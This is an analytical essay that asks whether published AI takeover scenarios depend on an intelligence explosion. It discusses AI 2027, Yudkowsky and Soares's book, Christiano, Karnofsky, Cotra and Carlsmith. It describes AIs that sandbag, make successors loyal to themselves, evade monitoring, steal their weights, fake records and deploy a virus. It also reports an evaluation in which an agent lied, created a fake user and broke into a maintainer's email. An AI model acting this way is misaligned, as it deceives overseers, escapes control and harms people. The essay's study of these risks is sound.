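The change from dishonesty to scheming has the least support of anything in the plot. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the team had no forecast for alignment comparable to its takeoff forecast. They listed goals an AI might have, chose one they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and made the AI misaligned partly because that was the team's median view when they started. A reader could accept every multiplier in the table and still doubt that Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

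### Agent-4 builds its successor

Agent-4 does most of the work on OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, the company's written list of goals and rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 holds back the small part of its alignment research that might expose it, along with any research that might lead to its replacement.

Agent-4 has to align Agent-5, the kind of problem its makers failed to solve, but it has far greater resources. It has 300,000 copies thinking at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers on the project and many Agent-3 copies whose judgement they can't trust. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the task is easier for Agent-4 in some ways, since it could build copies of itself into the new design. Agent-4 also doesn't have to work out all its own values first, because it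 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later.

AIs in older takeover stories usually escape, but Agent-4 stays inside its company, largely because of the intelligence explosion. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that escaped would soon fall behind the AIs still improving inside those companies. By staying, Agent-4 can win the trust of the company and then of the government. Lifland thought an AI would have the strongest reason to escape if it couldn't align its successor, because it would then face replacement whatever it did. Without the explosion, an escaped AI would have much longer before better systems outclassed it, so Agent-4 might choose to escape.

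How much of the handover remains depends on how we remove the step. Under a government ban, Agent-4 never gets the chance to shape Agent-5. If AI does the research but progress doesn't accelerate, Agent-4 can still shape Agent-5, but over years instead of weeks. It would then have to keep up its deception for much longer, and in the story the deception fails within a few weeks. Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do them badly.

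### Two endings

The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but not conclusive, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent is two months behind. At 50 times the ordinary pace, that lead amounts to about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so even a short pause looks like giving up the race. At the ordinary pace, the committee would be risking only two months of progress. The committee's reason for continuing to use Agent-4 in the race ending therefore depends almost entirely on the intelligence explosion.

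In that ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November 2027, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company and then to the government. According to *AI 2027*, December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. During 2028, AI-run factories build robots that build more factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and they jointly design a successor that replaces them both. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Neither AI overpowers the other, so this plot, unlike Bostrom's, does not need a single machine with a decisive lead over all the others.

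Part of the race ending would still work without superintelligence. *AI 2027* says its political plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as "a typical corporate lobbyist". Governments could come to depend on an AI like that even if progress continued at an ordinary pace. But the robot economy needs designs and management far beyond human ability, and the AI doesn't attack until that economy can run without people. Without AI improving itself, the extermination would therefore happen much later or not at all.

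In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to think in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't make much progress on them. The switch slows OpenBrain considerably, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70.

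The explosion then resumes. Safer-2 is aligned, and Safer-3, in February 2028, has a multiplier of 200. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending, and a small committee of people keeps control. Self-improvement happens in both endings but only one ends in extinction, so it is not sufficient for catastrophe in this scenario.

The happier ending may need self-improvement more than the other one does. AIs do most of the intellectual work of making Safer-2 trustworthy, and *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it alone. Without self-improvement, OpenBrain would lose that help but have far more time. The co-authors weren't confident that a few months would be enough. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a version with a longer, safer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics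 believable.

The earlier part of the story hardly depends on AI improving itself. AI disrupts the market for junior programmers in 2026, OpenBrain's models flatter and mislead people, and by January 2027 Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, when AI is still speeding up research only about threefold. Agent-2 would be worth stealing for its hacking ability alone, though China also wants it to speed up research.

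### What the authors have said since

*AI 2027* treats the speed of the explosion as uncertain. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end of that range, getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take nearly four years instead of nine months.

They later found that they had overestimated the step's early effects. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. Lifland explained to AXRP that this was wrong because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements sooner. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, published the *AI Futures Model*, which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, partly because it projects less help from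 AI before that point. The correction changes the scenario's dates much more than its events, because most of the acceleration comes after coding is automated.

Lifland's median estimate is now two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, with a 20% chance that it takes more than about ten. He considers slow takeoffs plausible but "less pressing", because "we can do stuff about them later". That is a reason to work on the fast case first only if people will use the extra time well, which Carlsmith gave reasons to doubt.

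In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, describes the slow case that sceptics put forward and replies to it. In their picture, if limits on compute and on the pace of the wider economy both hold, AIs get slightly smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the proceeds to get slightly smarter again, over decades. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since very capable AI ends up running much of the economy in the slow case too.

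The AI Futures Project came close to running the deletion test in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the core of the plan as a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of both scenarios, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the aim was to take about a decade over changes that might otherwise come in a single year.

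Superintelligence still arrives in Plan A. The team regard an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous enough to justify a treaty between rival powers, and they think people could survive superintelligence with ten more years to prepare. Someone who believed that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone would have to reject the plan, because a ten-year delay would help only if people used it to find better methods.

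## Does "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" need an intelligence explosion?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in a 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky made "FOOM", a name for a rapid intelligence explosion, famous in 2008, but he and Soares say the book's argument doesn't depend on one. At least one careful critic thinks it does, or that it depends on something very similar.

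### The argument in steps

The reviewer Peter Wildeford set out the book's argument point by point, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher who defends the book, reproduces the list in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. AI will keep improving until it surpasses people at everything, as it already has at chess and Go.
2. Developers grow AI models through training instead of designing them, so they neither understand nor control what a model values.
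3. A model that they train to be generally competent will develop goals of its own. Those goals won't match human values, and greater intelligence won't correct them.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and with nobody able to switch the AI off, so the AI will have reason to get rid of people.
5. People get only one try at giving a superintelligence the right values, because a failure would kill them.
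6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt large-scale AI development worldwide.

Self-improvement hardly appears in this list. Wildeford mentions it alongside speed and memory as an advantage that machines have over brains, but step 1 only requires progress to continue, whether humans or AIs are responsible for it. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say their argument doesn't need it. AI that builds smarter AI is one of perhaps a dozen things that might produce a "threshold effect", in which a small change has a huge result. A working long-term memory might be another, or simply making a model three or four times larger, since a human brain is larger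 than a chimpanzee's by roughly that much.

They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which two lumps of uranium that look much the same can behave very differently. If each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones on average, a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has died out after 500 generations. If each leads to 1.02, there are about 20 million neutrons by then.

Thresholds affect how early people need to act, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't change how things end. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of the supplement, allows that AI might start a feedback loop within six months, or that the field might stall for six years and then need six more for a new insight to mature. They expect a catastrophe either way, because their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways".

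### What Sable does without an explosion

The middle of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI that belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Within an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that the company's monitoring no longer detects thoughts about escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training then builds those thoughts into every later copy.

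This makes Sable's copies conspire but doesn't make them more intelligent. After stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and getting 2,000 chips, Sable tries to improve itself and fails. More training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to make improvements by hand. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has the same problem with its successor and solves it with 300,000 fast copies of itself. Sable has to work with roughly the intelligence it already has. It manipulates people, earns and steals money, sabotages rival AI companies, and builds a specialised version of itself that designs a virus. The virus causes waves of cancer, and robots gradually replace the workers who die.

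The intelligence explosion comes three years after Sable's escape, when Sable finally understands its own workings and rewrites itself repeatedly. Without it, the last chapter of the story would lose the molecular machines and the boiling oceans, but people would still be dying out in a world that Sable runs. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have gone almost straight from its opening to its end. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose a slower version because they thought readers would find it more believable.

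The jump in ability that makes Sable dangerous comes from human research and a great deal of compute. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic's engineers have given Sable long-term memory, reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, and a new method that makes it think better the more chips it runs on. In one night it gets through over a trillion of these strings. A person would need 14,000 years to do the same, even if each string were worth only one English word.

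That night Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but it holds back to avoid attention. In the story, Sable becomes brilliant at mathematics and able to defeat humanity on the same night. In reality, these abilities could arrive at different times, and Yudkowsky and Soares never offered the story's details as predictions.

### Collier's charge and Harms's reply

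Clara Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. She complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never explain why they expect it, although their conclusions depend on it. In the review's original wording, which Harms quotes, she called the missing piece an intelligence explosion and said it was "load-bearing for everything that follows". She mainly disputed step 5. She thought people would get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. In her view, they would be limited to one try only if today's AIs were so unlike the eventual superintelligence that studying them could teach nothing.

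Harms answered that steps 1 to 4 don't depend on speed, because training methods produce goals that nobody chose, whether AI takes one year or thirty to become superhuman. He added that an intelligence explosion needn't leave a single winner, and that the explosion in *AI 2027* comes from extending smooth trends.

On step 5, he compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but they get only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid. He thinks today's alignment research is likewise relevant but insufficient.

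Collier then conceded, in a comment on Harms's post, that she had used "the most extreme formulation" and that it wasn't accurate. She still argued that the book needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She also objected to the book's certainty, and said she would have accepted a more modest book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies.

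Readers then argued over whether Sable is such a discontinuity. Collier pointed out that new technology lets it find a way past its safeguards for the first time, overnight. Another reader in the thread replied that the book describes AI models having similar thoughts as far back as 2024, and that real training runs often combine several large advances at once. Sable is new mainly in being able to carry out its plans. A third reader thought Collier had some details wrong but was right that a sudden change in Sable's thinking both makes it more capable and breaks the monitoring. AI in Context's retelling keeps the plot but drops most of the technical advances and makes Sable resemble a scaled-up version of present models. The plot therefore depends less on a breakthrough, though a story can't show that the monitoring would fail.

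### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares defend step 5 in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the time when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "After" is the time when it could. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After, when the AI has the option of taking over and knows it. If you tried out your colleague Bob as the mock dictator of a small town before making him dictator of your country, his good behaviour in the town would be weak evidence of how he would behave with real power, because the townspeople could still throw him out.

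Developers might fool a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to be fooled is a different AI from one that can recognise a real opportunity. Developers might also study how a model thinks and predict what it would do with real power, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. This problem would exist without self-improvement, but self-improvement makes it worse, because an AI's successor may work quite differently inside from the model that people studied.

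The argument combines two claims. The first is that people can't undo a failure once an AI is able to win. The asteroid comparison supports this claim, which is true almost by definition, however fast AI improves. The second is that tests on weaker systems reveal too little about the first system that could win. The book needs this second claim to get from "one try" to "everyone dies" because, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, engineers who get one try sometimes succeed. The second claim's plausibility depends on the size of the gap between the last system that people can safely test and the first that could defeat them.

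Gradual progress should narrow that gap and raise the level of ability that a takeover requires. Collier argues that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on what defenders do and on slow work such as biological experiments. If weaker AIs have already found the worst security holes and sped up vaccine production, an AI that could have taken over an unprepared world may fail.

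But this only moves the threshold. To remove it, defenders would have to stay ahead of every AI and every group of AIs permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return at the moment any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for themselves. If people relied on several superintelligences to police one another, that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

The threshold might also be hard to see coming. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post responding to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the Sable story, distinguishes an AI's underlying intelligence from what people care about, such as whether it can outwit humanity. The second could change suddenly even if the first rises smoothly. As an invented example, suppose a takeover requires success at five separate tasks, and an AI's chance at each rises steadily from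 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of succeeding at all five rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The example is also somewhat reassuring, since an AI that attempted a takeover at the 3% stage would almost certainly fail, and people might notice.

It is harder to say whether they would learn enough from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, also in the supplement, contrasts AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Collier views this record more favourably, noting that overt hostility like that of "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, had become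 vanishingly rare by 2025. She agrees that the same techniques may not work on much more capable systems.

Gradual progress also means more than one dangerous step. If AI improves through twenty generations after it becomes able to win, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning on people, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Trustworthy earlier generations might keep later ones in check, which would lower that figure, but people would then depend on the first of those generations being trustworthy.

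So Harms is right that slow progress wouldn't make superintelligence safe, and the book's case for serious danger holds without an explosion. But its case for near-certain extinction is much weaker without a large gap. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't require a qualitative gap between present AI and superintelligence, though their best guess is that there is one.

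### The sharp left turn

Soares described such a gap three years before the book, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that at some point an AI would begin to do well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour would not carry over to those fields as its skill did. He called this the "sharp left turn".

His model for it is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they didn't adopt leaving descendants as their own goal. They kept the same desires and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

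Soares attributes the difference between skill and good behaviour to what training rewards. Many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning effectively, so learning some tasks helps an AI learn others. But an effective planner can pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers wanted. Habits such as accepting shutdown also interfere with most plans, so a better planner has more reason to find a way around them.

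In a footnote, Soares says that the sharp left turn is not recursive self-improvement, although self-improvement is one way it could happen. Humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. The sharp left turn therefore easily passes the deletion test.

The evidence for this story is weaker than its vividness suggests. Evolution had no foresight and couldn't inspect the minds it was producing, while AI developers can notice a problem and change how they train. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had. A commenter on the post added that any successful approach to alignment will exploit some difference between AI and evolution, so we can't use the comparison to predict which approaches will fail. Soares's model is also hard to test in advance. He said that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence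 against it, and he admitted that people who doubt it will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. This also means that years of well-behaved AI would do little to settle the matter.

### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes gets an even larger gap by supposing that present methods are a dead end. He expects a brain-like learning method to replace them, and he thinks it would need very little further research to go from its first impressive result to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that this would take between zero and two years. He also guesses that such a system could be trained to human level on something like a single gaming chip.

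Byrnes explains the difference from *AI 2027* using Bostrom's equation, in which the speed of progress is effort divided by recalcitrance. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance rises as new ideas get harder to find, but research effort grows faster because AIs are doing the work. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right method, so an ordinary amount of human effort will be enough. He thinks AI could speed up the last part, but that by the time it is that good at research, it will already be good at everything else. For this reason, he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on AI's skill at AI research.

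If Byrnes is right, experience with today's models would help little. The new systems would look unimpressive until shortly before they became superintelligent, and he doubts that anyone would put them to practical use in between. A few intermediate stages wouldn't reassure him, because at least one step between them would still be large enough to give an AI overwhelming power.

Byrnes admits that hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely lie undiscovered for years, but replies that nobody has yet worked out how the human brain learns. That gives no reason to expect researchers to find the brain's method before language models reach superintelligence by another route. Byrnes thought in 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, that their abilities would level off around existing human knowledge, and that they would remain research tools like search engines. The last claim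 now looks wrong, since agents at Anthropic run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

If language models discovered the new method, self-improvement would be part of the story again, because it would determine the timing. Byrnes considered this possibility but wasn't sure it mattered, since the dangerous part would come after the discovery either way.

### Would one project pull ahead?

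The oldest dispute about FOOM was about a different gap, the one between the leading project and everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on a shared blog in late 2008. Hanson described a hypothetical company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries at once. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

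Hanson noted that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. Innovators also sell, copy and leak ideas, so a company that shuts itself off gives up most of what the rest of the world discovers. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with many projects borrowing from each other and none far ahead.

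Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to redesign its own thinking was unlike any earlier tool. He also thought AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade improvements, so one could get far ahead of the rest within weeks or even hours. Hanson has been closer to right about trade so far, since leading AI companies use similar designs and quickly adopt each other's methods. But people did most of the research during those years, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen once that was no longer true.

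The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given head start produces. If capability, however it is measured, doubles once a year, a project that is three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the same three months make the project about 8,000 times as capable. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) makes a modern version of Hanson's case on these grounds. He argues that self-improvement is unlikely to double capability fast enough to give one project such a lead, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and the leading companies are close together. Weaker AIs could also form coalitions against one that was pulling ahead.

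Yudkowsky and Soares now answer with two examples that don't involve self-improvement, AlphaGo and ChatGPT. Each was basically alone in its class when it came out, although competitors had similar systems. But competitors later caught up with ChatGPT, so it supports a temporary lead much better than a decisive one. In 2022, Soares replied that humans pulled far ahead of every other species. That is a better example of a lasting lead, though other species couldn't copy human technology or hire away the inventors.

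If Hanson and Millidge are right, a single AI probably won't overpower everyone else, and Millidge thinks a world of many AIs would give people more chances to learn from failures. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow for many AIs, and their book mentions a version of its story in which thousands of them wait until they can win together. Rivalry among the AIs would protect people only if some of them sided with humans, or if they couldn't agree on how to divide what they took.

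## Which loss-of-control stories do without it?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an intelligence explosion as optional, but their story still requires an AI far more capable than any person. In other accounts, AI only has to be useful enough for companies and governments to install it almost everywhere, and people lose control because of the systems they have installed.

### Losing influence without a coup

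The best-known account of this kind is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which tells a two-part story of AI catastrophe. Christiano thought the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

The first part depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less help to someone who wants Bob to work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. The story then runs roughly as follows:

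1. People give AI systems stand-ins for what they want, such as profit for value to customers, or a low number of complaints for public safety.
2. The systems get better at improving these numbers, including in ways nobody wanted. Companies manipulate their customers and capture their regulators. Police forces suppress complaints and hide their failures.
3. People notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. This works for a while.
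4. The repairs become too complicated for people to manage, so they hand that job to AI systems too, which also pursue something measurable.
5. Large attempts at reform meet resistance from the systems that the reformers want to change.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People get richer for a time, and well-informed people can argue in good faith about whether the AIs' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper".

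These steps require AI reasoning to eventually outcompete human reasoning, at any speed, but they don't involve AI doing AI research. Christiano called a fast takeoff "a key risk factor" but said he would be scared even with several years to spare. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected much the same problems to occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

The first two steps are easy to believe, since schools already teach to the test and companies already chase quarterly profits. But societies have long lived with bad measures and have replaced some of the worst. The catastrophe depends on step 4, where correcting the measures becomes too hard for people and the AIs that help with it fail in the same way. If developers could train even one kind of AI that reliably helped Bob think, people might keep up with the corrections.

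Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar ending from a different cause in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. A ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to care what crowds think. As AI becomes better and cheaper at each of these roles, the people who run an institution have less reason to keep everyone else content. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, since many depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say.

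Losses in one area then cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a culture made largely by AI can lead people to accept those laws. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, without deceiving anyone or seeking power. So a method for aligning individual AI systems might not prevent this outcome, though it would remove much of the danger in Christiano's story.

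This account involves self-improvement only indirectly. It requires AI that can do nearly all human work, and since that includes AI research, companies would probably automate that too. But the research wouldn't have to accelerate. Institutions would still stop needing people even if new ideas became harder to find as fast as AI added researchers.

Much depends on whether people use their influence while they still have it. Voters could secure a legal claim on the AI economy before they lose their jobs, much as pensioners today have a claim on an economy they no longer work in. But courts, parliaments and police would have to enforce that claim while they themselves were ceasing to need people. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions. Nobody has seen what happens to a legal claim when almost none of its holders are useful to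 the state.

### Breakdown, and winning by numbers

The second part of Christiano's story does involve AI systems that want power. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence for its own sake will also score well, because scoring well is how it gets put to work. Developers therefore can't tell from the score whether their AI wants influence for its own sake.

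Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such "influence-seeking" systems. He was worried because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. But developers improve a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance he thought it "very plausible" that such systems would appear by default.

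At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful and seem harmless. The danger comes once society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster knocks out a few of these systems. The disruption pushes others into conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they fail too. The influence-seekers now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster than from continuing to behave.

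This differs from ordinary unreliability because the systems fail together. Suppose a country runs on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that even fifty do is practically zero. If they all run on the same model and fail for the same reason, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once.

Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. A reader objected that such wording misleads people into imagining a takeover without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example of that misreading. The reader argued that any useful army would be made of machines by the time of the breakdown, and that people would be unable to fight back even if they united.

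How capable would each AI have to be? Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives the lowest answer, since his AIs are no smarter than people and win by numbers. He took his figures from a forecasting report by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The compute that trained it could therefore pay for

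10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 320 million years. That is 320 million copies working for a year each, in a world with about 5 billion people of working age.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run a copy. If each copy needed ten times as much compute to run, there would be 32 million of them. If human-level AI took only 10^26 operations to train, and a copy still needed 10^14 operations a second, there would be about 32,000 copies, roughly the staff of a large company and too few to overpower humanity. But the AI's owner might well have far more chips than the training used, and could rent others. Reducing the compute needed for training weakens this particular calculation, but it also lets more people build the AI.

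The copies would still need somewhere to run that people couldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or fake the records of the company that owns them so that its machines appear to be doing the company's work. Keeping the number of copies small wouldn't necessarily be safer, because one escaped copy could then spread to the many computers that weren't already running such AI.

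Karnofsky's argument does not depend on AIs doing AI research, because several hundred million copies are already enough for it. The copies could also look for ways to run more of themselves on the same chips, and their numbers might then explode.

The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs would act together. He makes it deliberately, because he only wants to show that they would win if they did. Copies of a single model may well have the same goals. It is less clear why an AI trained to trade stocks would risk anything for one trained to run a warehouse. Companies that use similar methods may produce AIs that have more in common with each other than with people, but those AIs wouldn't necessarily help each other.

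### Carlsmith's six premises

The accounts so far are stories. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out the more general case as a list of premises, which makes it easier to check what they need. In simplified form, Carlsmith claims that by 2070:

1. Companies will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what power over people would let it do.
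2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the AI in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, which he sets at more than a trillion dollars.
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
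6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith originally gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, they come to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the premises mentions AI improving itself. Self-improvement could make the first premise true sooner, but ordinary progress has a good chance of making it true by 2070. Slower progress would matter more for premises 3, 4 and 5, because each depends on people failing to solve or contain a problem in the time they have. If a slower pace cut each of those three probabilities by a quarter, to take an illustrative figure, the total would fall from about 5% to about 2%, even though none of the premises requires self-improvement.

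### Two mixed cases

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) argues for the claim in its title. She imagines a company called Magma that trains an AI called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human judges approve of the results. The judges sometimes make mistakes, so the training, like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*, favours an AI that works out how its judges think and does whatever earns a high score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

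The rest of the story is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Magma puts a great many copies of Alex to work on research, including research on better AI. Science and technology start to advance too fast for people to follow, until the copies can seize control.

The cause of the misalignment in this story doesn't depend on self-improvement, but Alex's opportunity to take over partly does. If Alex's research led nowhere, people would understand their own laboratories and industries for much longer, and Alex would have to keep behaving well in the meantime. Sheer numbers, as in Karnofsky's argument, might eventually give it another opportunity. Cotra's argument therefore passes the deletion test as a warning about how companies train AI, but it becomes much less certain as a prediction of takeover.

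Christiano's view in 2026 is mixed in the same way, although he wrote the most influential account without an explosion. In November, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be making the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even a president would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

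Christiano explained the misalignment much as he had in 2019. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton called the method a temporary "band-aid", because it rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than for helping anyone, and AI systems are learning to game the grading.

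Christiano's example, in which the AI didn't need a better successor, came from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied about what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for it, and broke into the maintainer's email.

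Christiano's near-term story does depend on AI improving itself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought people would quite probably lose control *during* a rapid intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main worry for the very short term is the growing automation of AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario as one in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself outside the company, and becomes billions of superhuman AIs that take over the internet's infrastructure and then the government.

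Without self-improvement, the forecast for the next year loses most of its support. The three-year figure would also lose some, but it is hard to say how much because Christiano didn't divide it by cause. He has long argued that no single factor is essential. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said his audience could cut out "almost every single thing" he told them and some risk would remain.

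These positions are more compatible than they seem. William MacAskill had objected that the newer arguments about gradual progress share almost nothing with the older ones about an explosion except their conclusion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the two camps largely agree about what would happen once AI surpassed people at everything, including research. They disagree about the period before that, when serious trouble might already arrive. In 2019 Christiano described that earlier period, with AI spread widely through the economy. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported that in Toronto Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months, which would make that period very short.

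### Wouldn't slower progress give people time?

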